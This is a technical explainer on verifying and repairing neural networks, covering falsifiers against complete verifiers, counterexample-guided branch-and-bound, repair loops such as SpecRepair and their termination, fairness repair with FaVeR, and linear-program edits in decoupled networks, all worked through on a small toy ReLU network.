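Even the remaining cases may not have needed exhaustive search. The competition does not record which stage of a verifier found a counterexample, but the timings for ACAS Xu suggest that the winner, α,β-CROWN, found its counterexamples at an early stage. Both falsifiers missed five of the 47 violations. α,β-CROWN found each of the five in about half a second or less, while most of its proofs on the same benchmark took at least 1.4 seconds. Better starting points or more restarts could explain why it found violations that the falsifiers missed. Two other verifiers were slower on one of the five, with CORA taking 44 seconds and Bright 36.

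The counts are also weak evidence of how useful the counterexamples are. At least 35 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations concern the specification that Katz and colleagues decided was too strict. The counts don't show how often trained networks have faults either, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps a small proportion of questions with known adversarial examples, to catch verifiers that "prove" false statements. For the power grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the questions until a simple PGD attack found nothing. Three verifiers still found six violations among its 69 questions, and SobolBox found three, so other kinds of search can find faults that PGD misses.

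### Comparisons on the same inputs

Before the competition began, Croce and Hein (2018) described the trade-off between exact methods and attacks in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. Exact methods based on integer programming could find the adversarial example closest to the original image, but only for small networks. Attacks were faster but didn't guarantee finding the closest one. Croce and Hein proposed a compromise that searches the network's linear regions directly, because the problem is much easier within a single region. This attack doesn't follow the network's gradient from step to step, so it is harder to fool with defences that make gradients useless.

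A more recent paper, *E-Globe* (2026), measures how severe the counterexamples are. Every input an attack tries gives an upper limit on the lowest possible score. *E-Globe* ran PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.01 and 0.03 per pixel value. PGD took about 0.002 seconds on average, but its scores were often more than 0.2 away from the optimum, and when it found no counterexample, it gave no useful limit. E-Globe's own method, which uses nonlinear programming, came within 0.005 of the optimum on all 100 images.

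PGD is good at showing that a fault exists, but it often returns a mild example. In the toy network, stopping at the first violation gives an output of 2.2, while the worst output is 3. This may matter less for repair than expected, since Boetius and colleagues found that falsifiers can make repair considerably faster.

### Branch-and-bound as an attack

Branch-and-bound can also be used mainly to find counterexamples. A proof has to cover every piece, so the order in which the search visits them hardly matters. But when a counterexample exists, a good order can lead early to a piece that contains one and save almost all the work.

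The verifier ACT, from the University of New South Wales, builds on this idea. It draws on *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025). It takes Monte Carlo tree search from the second, which spends more effort on branches that have looked promising while still trying others. ACT found 46 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations, eight more than SuperSimple. On CIFAR-100 it found only 14 of 33, while SuperSimple found all of them. The image networks are much larger, and a good search order helps little if each piece takes too long to process.

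### How a false alarm guides the search

Branch-and-bound produces its own candidate counterexamples. Whenever its estimate fails to prove the specification, the verifier can run the real network on the input with the worst estimated value, as the verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) does. If the real network meets the specification on that input, the input is called a spurious counterexample.

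*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, from March 2026, uses the spurious counterexample to choose which unit to split next. The method, DRG-BaB, finds this counterexample with almost no extra computation, because the verifier already has a linear lower bound on the score, w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input. Over a box of inputs, this bound is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the top.

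For each unstable unit, DRG-BaB then measures how far the upper line lies above the true ReLU at that input and multiplies this gap by the unit's influence on the estimate. It splits the unit with the largest product. It considers only units for which the estimate uses the upper line, because the verifier can already adjust the slope of the lower line without splitting.

The toy network shows why this helps. With a limit of 3.1, the estimate reached 3.33 at (1, 1), which was a false alarm. Both units have totals between −1 and 2, so the width of their ranges doesn't help choose which one to split. But at (1, 1), the first unit's total is 2, where the upper line meets the ReLU and the gap is zero. The second unit's total is 1, where the line gives 4/3 and the gap is 1/3. Splitting the second unit proves the property, as before. Splitting the first would leave the estimate at 3.33 in the half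 where that unit is on.

The unit with the widest range is also not always the best one to split. In an example from the paper, one unit's total ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, their totals are 8 and 0. The gap between the relaxation's upper bound and the true output is 1 for the first unit and 2 for the second, so it is better to split the second, even though its range is narrower.

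A failed PGD run cannot give this kind of guidance, because it ends at an input that satisfies the specification in the real network and may satisfy it in the estimate too. Ordinary gradients are also a poor substitute for the estimate's own weights. Using them instead raised the average number of branches on one CIFAR-10 network from 8 to about 311,000.

Results against BaBSR, a standard rule for choosing splits, were mixed. On that network, DRG-BaB cut the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8, but the time fell only from 9.8 to 7.1 seconds. On a wider network it was faster on 93% of questions, but a few very hard ones raised its average from about 33,500 branches to 52,900. The experiments measure branches and time across all questions, so they do not show whether DRG-BaB finds more real counterexamples or just reaches proofs sooner.

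### When exhaustive search finds more

The case for using a complete verifier is clearest when faults are rare. On the SoundnessBench benchmark, which grew out of *SoundnessBench* (2024), PGD found no counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 45. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, but another verifier, Vibecheck, which was built with the coding agent Claude Code, found 39. However, the faults were planted, and nobody knows how often ordinary training leaves faults this well hidden.

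Complete verifiers are more practical for small networks with few inputs, partly because exhaustive search can finish on them. Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries. The ACAS Xu specifications also cover large ranges of speeds and distances, so an attack may start far from the fault. The robot controllers were also tiny, and gradient attacks missed some of their collision faults. Running a complete verifier on networks like these takes little compute and shows whether a fault exists when an attack finds none.

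For networks that have already been hardened, the evidence that a complete verifier is needed is weaker than one might expect. PGD found violations in 662 of 1,080 questions on the safeNLP classifiers, even though their developers had trained them against PGD. Adversarial training adds the examples an attack finds to the training data, so one might expect the remaining faults to be those the attack tends to miss. On the classifiers trained for provable robustness, SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. For five of them, SuperSimple took between 0.9 and 31 seconds and α,β-CROWN between 2 and 29, while one of α,β-CROWN's proofs on the same benchmark took 481 seconds. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 questions unanswered, and any of those may have a counterexample that neither method found.

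The benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, gives a rough idea of what a thorough attack misses. Its proposers discarded every image on which the PGD attack found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, then kept 200 of the remaining questions. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 safe. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

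## Does retraining on counterexamples remove the fault?

The obvious repair is to add the counterexample to the training data with an allowed output and continue training. This usually corrects the network's output on the counterexample, but it guarantees nothing about any other input and can create violations where the network used to be correct.

The toy network shows how badly this can go. Write w1 and w2 for the weights that connect its two hidden units to the output. Both start at 1:

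f = w1·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1) + w2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

Suppose a verifier has returned the counterexample (0.9, 0.9), where the output is 2.6, and someone retrains these two weights on two examples. One is the counterexample with a corrected output of 2, and the other is (0.6, 0.6) with its existing output of 1.4, to preserve the network's old behaviour. Setting w1 to −0.2 and w2 to 2.6 brings the training loss to zero. But the output at (1, 0) has risen from 2 to 5.2, and the output at (0.5, 1) has fallen from 1.5 to −0.3. The share of the square that breaks the specification has risen from a sixth to about 55%.

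A real training set has thousands of examples and would prevent a distortion this large, but the network can still make errors between them. Each weight affects the output over a large part of the input space. The first unit is on in three quarters of the square, so changing w1 changes the output at all of those points, but the training loss measures error only at the training examples.

### Search, fix, search again

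Counterexample-guided repair checks the whole input set after every change. In the version that Boetius and colleagues analyse, each round has two steps:

1. Find the cheapest change to the network (the one with the lowest J) that gives an allowed output to every counterexample found so far.
2. Run the verifier. If it returns a new counterexample, add it to the list and go back to step 1. If it proves the specification, stop.

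The guarantee comes entirely from the last run of the verifier. The list keeps old counterexamples so that a later round cannot bring them back. Boetius and colleagues also prove that if the loop ends, its result is the cheapest repair there is. Step 1 has to satisfy only a finite list of inputs, so its answer can never cost more than the best full repair. If that answer turns out to satisfy the specification everywhere, it must be the best full repair. (If step 1 finds only a local optimum, the result is a local optimum too.)

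We can apply this to the toy network, changing only w1 and taking J to be the distance of w1 from 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the first unit outputs 1.7 and the second 0.9, so the output is 1.7·w1 + 0.9, which is at most 2 when w1 is at most 1.1/1.7, or about 0.647. Setting w1 to that value shrinks the faulty triangle from a sixth of the square to an eighteenth, but the output at the corner (1, 1) is still 2·w1 + 1, or about 2.29. The verifier returns that corner as the next counterexample, and removing it lowers w1 to 0.5.

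With w1 at 0.5, the output in region A, where both units are on, is 2.5·x1 − 0.5, which never exceeds 2. The largest outputs in the other regions are 0.75, 2 and 0, so the verifier finds no more counterexamples and the loop ends after two rounds. An optimal verifier would have returned (1, 1) first, and the loop would have ended after one round.

The repair also changes many outputs that were fine. It lowers the output wherever the first unit is on, for example from 1.5 to 0.75 at (0.5, 1).

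Sometimes no change to the chosen weights can repair the fault. Suppose the limit were 1.9 instead of 2. At (1, 0) the first unit outputs zero, so f is 2 there for every value of w1. An exact solver would report that step 1 has no solution, which shows the developer that other weights have to change. Gradient training would keep failing to remove the point without showing this.

### How to remove a counterexample

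In the toy network, each counterexample gives one linear inequality for w1, and finding the smallest change takes one line of algebra. A method called minimal modification uses the verifier Marabou to search for the smallest weight change in real networks. This takes a lot of computation, because the solver has to find weights as well as handle the ReLUs.

Adding counterexamples to the training data is simpler. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, keep the input of each counterexample and replace its output with the nearest one the specification allows. They sample 20 noisy copies around the corrected point and keep those that satisfy the specification. Each round trains a new network from random weights on the enlarged data set. The new network is likely to get the old counterexamples right because their corrected versions are in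 the data, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

Zavatteri and colleagues tested retraining on counterexamples with a network for a household robot. The network reads 28 numbers that describe a room and scores how appropriate each of eight actions is, based on people's ratings. The first specification requires mopping the floor to get the lowest score when a child is within 0.6 metres. They tried five network sizes with three learning rates each. All 15 runs ended with a proof that the network met the specification, after 16 to 65 rounds, and the error on test data barely changed.

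The second specification requires that mopping with a person within 0.6 metres never score higher than mopping with an animal within 0.6 metres. Twelve of the 15 runs needed at most 11 rounds, but the others needed 62, 97 and 136. The longest took more than 14 hours and added about 118,000 examples to a training set of 8,840. Its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161, and the error also rose substantially in the other two long runs. Part of the trouble may be that 2.7% of the original data broke this specification, so the old examples conflicted with the new ones.

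SpecRepair, the method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, continues training from the existing weights and adds a penalty for each counterexample:

training loss + μ1·max(0, −s(N(x1; θ))) + μ2·max(0, −s(N(x2; θ))) + …

The counterexamples are x1, x2 and so on, and s is the score defined earlier, so a penalty is zero once its counterexample has an allowed output. Every μ starts at 1. After each round of training, SpecRepair doubles μ for the counterexamples that are still violations and trains again.

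This example uses the toy network with (w1 − 1)² as the training loss, (0.9, 0.9) as the only counterexample, and a starting μ of 1/16, the value Boetius and colleagues use in their later experiments. The best w1 is then about 0.947, which gives an output of 2.51. Doubling μ three times moves w1 to 0.894, 0.788 and finally 0.647, where the output is exactly 2. Doubling μ again would not change w1, because the penalty is already zero.

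Once the known counterexamples are gone, SpecRepair runs its falsifier again. If the falsifier finds no new ones, SpecRepair runs the verifier ERAN. It keeps the original training loss in its objective to protect accuracy. If the original data are unavailable, as for ACAS Xu, SpecRepair trains on the old network's outputs at randomly sampled inputs.

### Can the loop run for ever?

Each round can uncover a new counterexample, and a continuous input set has infinitely many inputs. Boetius and colleagues worked out when the loop must still end:

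| Model | Inputs the specification covers | Counterexample the verifier returns | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | a box or other bounded shape with flat sides | most-violating | yes |
| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier | a box | most-violating | yes |
| Neural network | a bounded set | most-violating | unknown |
| Neural network | an unbounded set | most-violating | no |
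| Any of these | any | arbitrary | no |

The two positive results assume a linear specification, and in all cases step 1 must succeed in every round. For a linear model, the worst input in a box is always at a corner. For a single ReLU neuron, some corner is also a worst input, because raising one input while holding the others fixed can move the output in only one direction. A box has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that is already on the list. Step 1 keeps the output at every listed corner allowed, and since this corner is the worst input, the specification holds everywhere in the box. The number of corners doubles with every extra input, so the number of rounds could be very large.

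The toy network is an easy case because its largest output is at a corner of the box whenever both output weights are positive. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box, and it moves when the weights change, so this argument fails.

The example with an unbounded input set has one weight θ, one input x that can be any number, and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The specification requires the outputs to add up to at least 1, and J, the quantity to minimise, is the first output. Setting θ to −1 solves the problem, because the first output is then 1 whatever x is. But J is then 1, while it is 0 for every θ of zero or more, so the loop tries θ = 0. The verifier returns, say, x = 5, and the loop raises θ to 6. The verifier then returns x = 10, and the loop raises θ to 11. This continues without end, and θ moves further from the solution each time. The network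 is slightly unusual, and for a standard architecture Boetius and colleagues show the same behaviour only when the repair may change a single parameter. Real inputs such as pixels and sensor readings are also bounded, unlike x in this example.

The result on arbitrary counterexamples matters more in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first one they find. The proof uses the model θ − x, with x between 0 and 1. The output must be at least 0 for every x, so θ must be at least 1. J is the size of θ, so the loop starts with θ = 0 and raises it only as far as the counterexamples found so far require.

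Suppose the verifier returns 1/6, which is a counterexample because 0 − 1/6 is negative. The loop raises θ to 1/6. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and in round N it returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2). Each of these inputs is slightly larger than the current θ, so each is a valid counterexample, but θ only approaches 1/2 and never reaches it. Half of the inputs therefore remain violations forever. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, which would complete the repair.

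The toy network can get stuck in the same way. If the verifier returns points on the top edge that move gradually from (0.7, 1) towards (0.8, 1), w1 falls towards 0.778 and never reaches 0.5.

The creeping depends on each repair moving the counterexample only just inside the allowed set. Suppose instead that step 1 gives every listed counterexample a score of at least a margin ε > 0, and that moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d. A new counterexample scores below zero under the current weights, while the old ones score at least ε, so it lies more than ε/L from all of them. A bounded input set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. This argument requires step 1 to succeed in every round and L to stay below some fixed limit as the weights change. The number of rounds it allows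 is extremely large for images. Even on θ − x, a margin of 0.0001 allows up to 10,000 rounds.

Boetius and colleagues used that margin in most of their experiments, which may help explain why their loops ended. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which builds stability certificates for control systems, ties its training margin to what its verifier requires so that the loop does not stall with the training loss already at zero.

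Without a margin, it was still unknown in 2023 whether the loop always ends in the most important case, an ordinary network with bounded inputs and an optimal verifier, and no later result seems to have settled this. Zavatteri and colleagues concede that their loop may run forever, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. That argument looks weak, because the theory bounds how often a network errs on random inputs, and a single violation anywhere is enough to keep the loop going. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repair loop for controllers ends, but it modifies regions of the input space instead of retraining.

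Deciding whether a repair exists, meaning weights that give every input an allowed output, is harder than verification. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) places this problem one level above verification in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places it in a related hierarchy for problems about real numbers. In a repair problem, unknown weights are multiplied by unknown unit values, so the problem is nonlinear even after fixing which units are on.

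### What happens in practice

Boetius and colleagues also tested whether the choice of counterexample matters. They modified ERAN so that it could run either as an early-exit verifier or as an optimal one, and used SpecRepair's penalty method for step 1. The main test cases were:

- 50 repairs of a small digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each repair had to make the network robust around 25 training images at once.
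- 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks.
- 100 repairs of a 20-unit network that predicts whether two particles will collide, each covering ten inputs.

All 34 ACAS Xu repairs concern the "clear of conflict" specification that Katz and colleagues had decided was too strict. The repairs therefore test the method on real networks, but they don't correct any behavior the designers wanted changed.

The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, as the theory suggests. On the digit and ACAS Xu networks, the early-exit verifier was still faster overall in most cases, because finding the worst counterexample took more time than the fewer rounds saved. Every repair of those networks with the early-exit verifier succeeded within the three-hour limit, while about 18% of the ACAS Xu repairs and 4% of the digit repairs with the optimal verifier ran out of time. On the collision network, the two were about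 equally fast, and each succeeded in 90% of cases.

No loop showed signs of running for ever. The failed repairs either ran out of time or got stuck in step 1, where training could not remove a counterexample already on the list. This training failure is probably the more important limit in practice. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a similar problem for controllers, where counterexamples accumulate and training fails unless the controller almost works at the start.

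Falsifiers made the loop even faster in many cases. On the digit network, a gradient attack was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier, and its counterexamples were sometimes more severe. Boetius and colleagues ran the attack until it found nothing more and only then called the verifier, which often found a few more counterexamples. This combination was the fastest method in 70% of the digit repairs, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On the ACAS Xu networks, the attack generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's own falsifier did find them, about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier, but using it sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the final proofs.

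These results differ from those of the original SpecRepair experiments, where Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that more repairs succeeded when the search continued to the lowest score instead of stopping at the first violation. They used a quick falsifier, though, so continuing may have taken much less computation than it does with a complete verifier.

Linear models offer a rare chance to measure how many possible repairs the loop misses. Boetius and colleagues repaired small linear models that predict a number's position in a sorted list. Such a model's worst error on any interval is at one of the two ends, so the specification reduces to a finite list of constraints, and a solver can find the best repair directly or show that none exists. With an allowed error of 100 positions, 72% of the models could meet the specification. SpecRepair succeeded on 58% of the models, and Ouroboros,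 which adds counterexamples to the data and refits the line, succeeded on 30%. With an allowed error of 150, the figures were 97%, 94% and 77%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the loops, because Boetius and colleagues stopped SpecRepair after two rounds and Ouroboros after five. Even so, a loop's failure to find a repair is poor evidence that none exists.

### SpecRepair against its rivals

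Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with minimal modification and two other methods, nRepair and DL2. nRepair leaves the original network unchanged and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. DL2 adds the specification to the training loss but gives no guarantee. The researchers counted a repair as successful only if ERAN proved the specification.

| Task | Repairs attempted | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 | Minimal modification |
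|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 36 | 28 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits, one image at a time | 100 | 100 | 84 | 10 | not run |
| Digits, 10 images at a time | 10 | 10 | 0 | not supported | not run |
| Digits, 25 images at a time | 4 | 3 | 0 | not supported | not run |
| CIFAR-10 colour images, one at a time | 100 | 88 | not supported | 100 | not run |

Minimal modification timed out on the ACAS Xu networks, and the researchers left it out of the image tests because Marabou failed to produce counterexamples there. On CIFAR-10, DL2, which trains with the specification in the loss, repaired more networks than SpecRepair, but it took about six times as long and its repaired networks were less accurate. So this kind of training can produce a network that passes verification without repeated rounds of verifying and retraining.

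In the ACAS Xu row, 33 of the 36 cases use the same over-strict specification, and every success by any method is among those 33. One of the other three is the N2,9 fault that Reluplex found, which Katz and colleagues had expected retraining to fix. SpecRepair ran out of time on it, ERAN could not determine whether nRepair's result was correct, and DL2 failed.

One of SpecRepair's 28 successful repairs produced a network that gives the same advice as the original on only 14.5% of sampled inputs. It passed because the specification covers only a slow, distant intruder and restricts only the score for "clear of conflict". The median agreement among the successful repairs was 99.5%. In later experiments by Boetius and colleagues, repairing the same original network gave 99.5% agreement when the early-exit verifier supplied the counterexamples, and 14.5% again when SpecRepair's falsifier did.

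### Repairing unfair networks

A network is individually fair if changing only a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, never changes its decision. A counterexample is then a pair of inputs that match in everything else but get different decisions. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaVeR, a tool that uses such pairs to repair networks. FaVeR allows the other attributes to differ by up to 0.01.

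FaVeR adjusts the network's weights and biases directly instead of retraining it. When its verifier returns a pair of inputs, FaVeR runs the network on both and measures how much each unit's value differs between them. It selects the units whose difference is above the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences in the network. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, it slightly lowers each selected unit's incoming weights and bias, by an amount proportional to their size and to the difference. It undoes any change that reduces accuracy by more than a set tolerance, then runs the verifier again.

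Fayyazi and colleagues prove that this loop always ends, but only because FaVeR adjusts each unit at most once, so it can run out of units while the network is still unfair. They also prove that a small enough adjustment reduces the difference in the network's outputs for the current pair of inputs. This proof does not cover other pairs, so the verifier's final check is still needed to establish fairness.

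The evaluation of FaVeR covered 26 networks with 10 to 900 units, which predict income, credit risk, reoffending or whether a customer will accept a bank's offer. Three were already fair. FaVeR repaired the other 23, and its verifier proved each repaired network fair. The slowest took 140 seconds. No network lost more than 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

The credit results suggest that some of these repairs are less useful than they sound. Four of the five credit networks were unfair, with accuracies between 70.67% and 71.37%. After repair, all four had an accuracy of exactly 69.33%, and none gave different answers to similar people in random samples. The fifth was fair from the start and also scored 69.33%, as did the networks produced by a rival repair method. The simplest explanation is that all these networks give every applicant the same answer. A verifier will prove such a network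 fair by this definition, but a lender could not use it to tell applicants apart.

On the income data, one repaired network still gave different answers to the two members of 5.3% of sampled pairs of similar people, down from 7.3%. The sampling may use a looser idea of similarity than the proof, which covers only pairs that differ in race and match to within 0.01 on everything else. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that most fairness repairs work from data and often fail for people outside the sample. It proposes bounding the network's outputs over a whole set of similar people during the repair.

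## Why is a proved weight edit hard, and how do decoupled layers help?

Most of the repair loops described so far change the weights by trial and error, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether a suitable change exists. Computing the change directly would avoid both problems. In the toy network this took one line of algebra, but only because w1 is an output weight. The same calculation doesn't work for weights inside the network.

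### Slopes and borders

The second hidden unit of the toy network computes 2·x1 − x2. If the 2 is replaced with a variable a, the unit is on wherever x2 is less than a·x1. Changing a therefore changes how steeply the output rises with x1 where the unit is on, and it also moves the boundary between two linear regions. For example, lowering a from 2 to 1 changes the output in region A from 3·x1 + x2 − 1 to 2·x1 + x2 − 1 and moves one edge of A from the line x2 = 2·x1 to x2 = x1. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role coupling.

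This change happens to repair the network, since the largest output is now 2, at (1, 1). Finding such changes by calculation is hard. At the input (0.6, 1), the first unit outputs 1.6 and the second outputs ReLU(0.6·a − 1). As a falls from 2 to 5/3, the total output falls from 1.8 to 1.6. The second unit then becomes inactive, which puts the input in a different region, and the output stays at 1.6 for any lower a. Extrapolating from the gradient at a = 2 would give an output of 1.2 at a = 1, instead of 1.6. In a deep network, every unit after the edited weight can add a bend like this, and each input on the repair list has its own set of bends.

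Changing weights in two layers at once adds a second difficulty, because the unknown weights multiply each other. Wurm shows that these products make verification hard even without ReLUs. If every unit passes its total on unchanged, the standard verification questions take polynomial time. But if each weight may vary within a small interval, deciding whether the network can produce a forbidden output becomes as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. Narrowing the intervals does not make the problem easier. Editing a single layer avoids the products, but the bends from the ReLUs remain.

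### Why one layer is already hard

Even one-layer repair is NP-hard. Tao and colleagues credit this result to *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020), but that paper's reduction from repair to verification shows only that one-layer repair is no harder than verification.

The other direction follows from the 3-SAT network of Katz and colleagues, which has one input per variable and whose output can reach the number of clauses only if the formula can be satisfied. We can add a layer in front of it, with a single input that is always 1 and one unit per variable. Each weight into this layer starts at 0.5, and the repair may change it by at most 0.5, so the new units can take any values between 0 and 1 independently of one another. An allowed change can make the output reach the number of clauses if and only if the formula can be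 satisfied. Deciding whether a one-layer repair of limited size exists is therefore NP-hard, even when the repair list contains a single input.

*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) proves that when all the weights are free, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can fit a list of points exactly is NP-hard, even for points in a plane.

A solver can still handle the bends in ReLUs directly. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) represents ReLUs with on/off variables and searches for changes to one layer that meet the output constraints with the lowest training loss. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can take exponential time to solve.

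### Editing the last layer

The last layer is an exception because no ReLU comes after it. For a given input, the values that reach it are fixed, and the output is their weighted sum. In the toy network, the output at (0.9, 0.9) is 1.7·w1 + 0.9·w2 whatever the two weights are. Changing them cannot switch a unit on or off, so the borders do not move.

Goldberger and colleagues developed the method that the comparisons in the last section call minimal modification. It can edit any single layer by swapping the roles of inputs and weights. A verifier normally holds the weights fixed and searches for an input. Here the input is fixed, and the researchers build a second network whose inputs are the weight changes. For the toy network at (0.9, 0.9), with changes d1 and d2 to the two weights of the second hidden unit, this second network computes

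1.7 + ReLU(0.9 + 0.9·d1 + 0.9·d2)

The verifier then looks for values of d1 and d2 between −δ and δ that bring this output down to 2 or less. Repeating the search with different values of δ narrows in on the smallest one that works, 1/3. Each additional input on the list needs its own copy of the second network, and verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the query.

For the last layer, the question no longer involves a ReLU and becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly. Goldberger and colleagues used a linear program when they measured a repair by its largest change to any weight. When they measured it by the sum of the absolute changes, they used the verifier Marabou instead, wrongly believing that absolute values ruled out a linear program. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the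 same sum with a linear program by adding extra variables.

The first test was to remove watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner trains it to label unexpectedly so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. The network was a digit classifier with 1,500 weights in its last layer and 100 watermarks. The linear program could compute an edit that removed all 100, while the version with Marabou was practical only for up to five. The edits could also remove watermarks they did not target. In one run, an edit meant to remove five watermarks removed 80.

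In the second test, Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair N2,9, the ACAS Xu network in which Reluplex had found a fault. They ran a counterexample-guided loop that edited only the last layer. The first two edits changed one weight each, and the third changed two. They stopped the loop after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third edit. The counterexamples were far apart, so the fault was probably not confined to one small area.

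*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends this line of work to changes in several layers.

### Two copies of the network

Sotoudeh and Thakur make every layer as easy to edit as the last one by splitting the two effects of a weight between two copies of the network. They call the result a decoupled network. The activation channel decides which units are on, and the value channel computes the output. For an input x:

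1. Run the activation channel on x as an ordinary network and record which units are on.
2. Run the value channel on the same x. Each unit computes its weighted sum as usual. It passes this sum on if the matching unit in the activation channel was on, and outputs zero otherwise. The sign of its own sum makes no difference.
3. Return the output of the value channel.

The two copies start with identical weights, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes weights only in the value channel, so every input keeps its activation pattern and the borders stay in place. A unit in the value channel can now output a negative number, which a ReLU never does.

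The construction also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. The value unit then replaces the curve with its tangent at the activation unit's total.

The central theorem is that, for any fixed input, the output is exactly linear in the changes to one layer of the value channel. This holds because the layers before the edited one are unchanged, so the edited layer receives fixed numbers, and its weighted sums are linear in its weights. Each later layer multiplies by fixed weights and applies a fixed pattern of on and off units, which preserves this linearity.

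In the toy network, let a now be the weight on x1 in the second unit of the value channel only. The output at (0.6, 1) becomes 1.6 + (0.6·a − 1), which is linear in a everywhere. At a = 1 the output is 1.2, the value predicted by the gradient.

The theorem covers one layer at a time, because changing two layers at once brings back the products of unknown weights. For future work, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using a quadratic program or editing one layer after another.

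### Turning a repair into a linear program

Write Δ for the list of changes to the chosen layer. The theorem then gives

N'(x) = N(x) + J·Δ

where N is the original network and N' the repaired one. J is the Jacobian, a table with one row per output and one column per weight in the layer. Each entry says how much that output rises for each unit of increase in that weight. Deep learning software can calculate the Jacobian with the same kind of derivatives that training uses. In an ordinary network, the formula is reliable only for small changes, but in a decoupled network it holds for changes of any size.

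For each input on the list, the specification gives a set of linear inequalities on the output. For an image classifier, there is one inequality per wrong label, requiring the right label to score at least as high. Substituting N(x) + J·Δ for the output makes the inequalities linear in Δ, the only unknown. The solver then finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them, measured by either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change.

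Suppose the repair of the toy network may change the second value unit's two weights by d1 and d2 and its bias by d3. The counterexample (0.9, 0.9) gives

2.6 + 0.9·d1 + 0.9·d2 + d3 ≤ 2

Minimising the total size of the changes puts the whole change on the bias, with d3 = −0.6. Minimising the largest change spreads it evenly, at about −0.21 each. The list can also include inputs that the network already gets right, which forces the repair to keep them right.

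The procedure takes polynomial time in the size of the list and the layer. Which of the two steps takes longer depends on the network. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, calculating Jacobians took much of the time on an image classifier, because their software had no fast routine for it. The linear program took most of the time on a small digit classifier.

### From points to regions

Because the borders stay fixed, the same method can repair a continuous region. The repaired network is still linear inside each linear region, so its output at any point of a flat-sided shape there lies between the outputs at the shape's corners. If the corner outputs all lie in an allowed set with flat sides, so do all the outputs in between. It is therefore enough to list the corners of every linear region that overlaps the specification and run a point repair on them.

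In the toy network, the second unit is on in two regions, which have five corners between them. Changes to this unit have no effect anywhere else. One possible repair adds −0.5·x1 − x2 + 0.5 to the unit's value channel. If the solver minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it adds −1.25·x1 + 0.25 instead.

| Corner | Original output | After adding −0.5·x1 − x2 + 0.5 | After adding −1.25·x1 + 0.25 |
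|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

Both repairs keep all five outputs between 0 and 2, which proves the specification on the whole square without rerunning the verifier. The first repair changes the weights and bias by a total of 2, and the second by 1.5.

A corner usually belongs to several regions, and the list must include it once for each region. At (0.5, 1) the second unit's total is exactly zero, so the unit could count as either on or off. Each region's calculation must use the activation pattern from inside that region.

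Finding all the corners takes the most computation. Earlier theoretical work suggests that the number of linear regions grows roughly as m^n for a network with m units and a specification with n dimensions. With 300 units, there would be about 300 regions along a line, 90,000 in a plane and 2.4 trillion in five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the regions quickly only along lines in large networks and in planes in medium-sized ones.

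Lines were enough for the foggy digits, and finding the 16,024 corners from 100 lines took about a second. The linear program then took 13 seconds for the last layer, with about 1,000 weights, and more than ten minutes for the layer before it, with about 10,000. The researchers did not try the first layer because it has far more weights.

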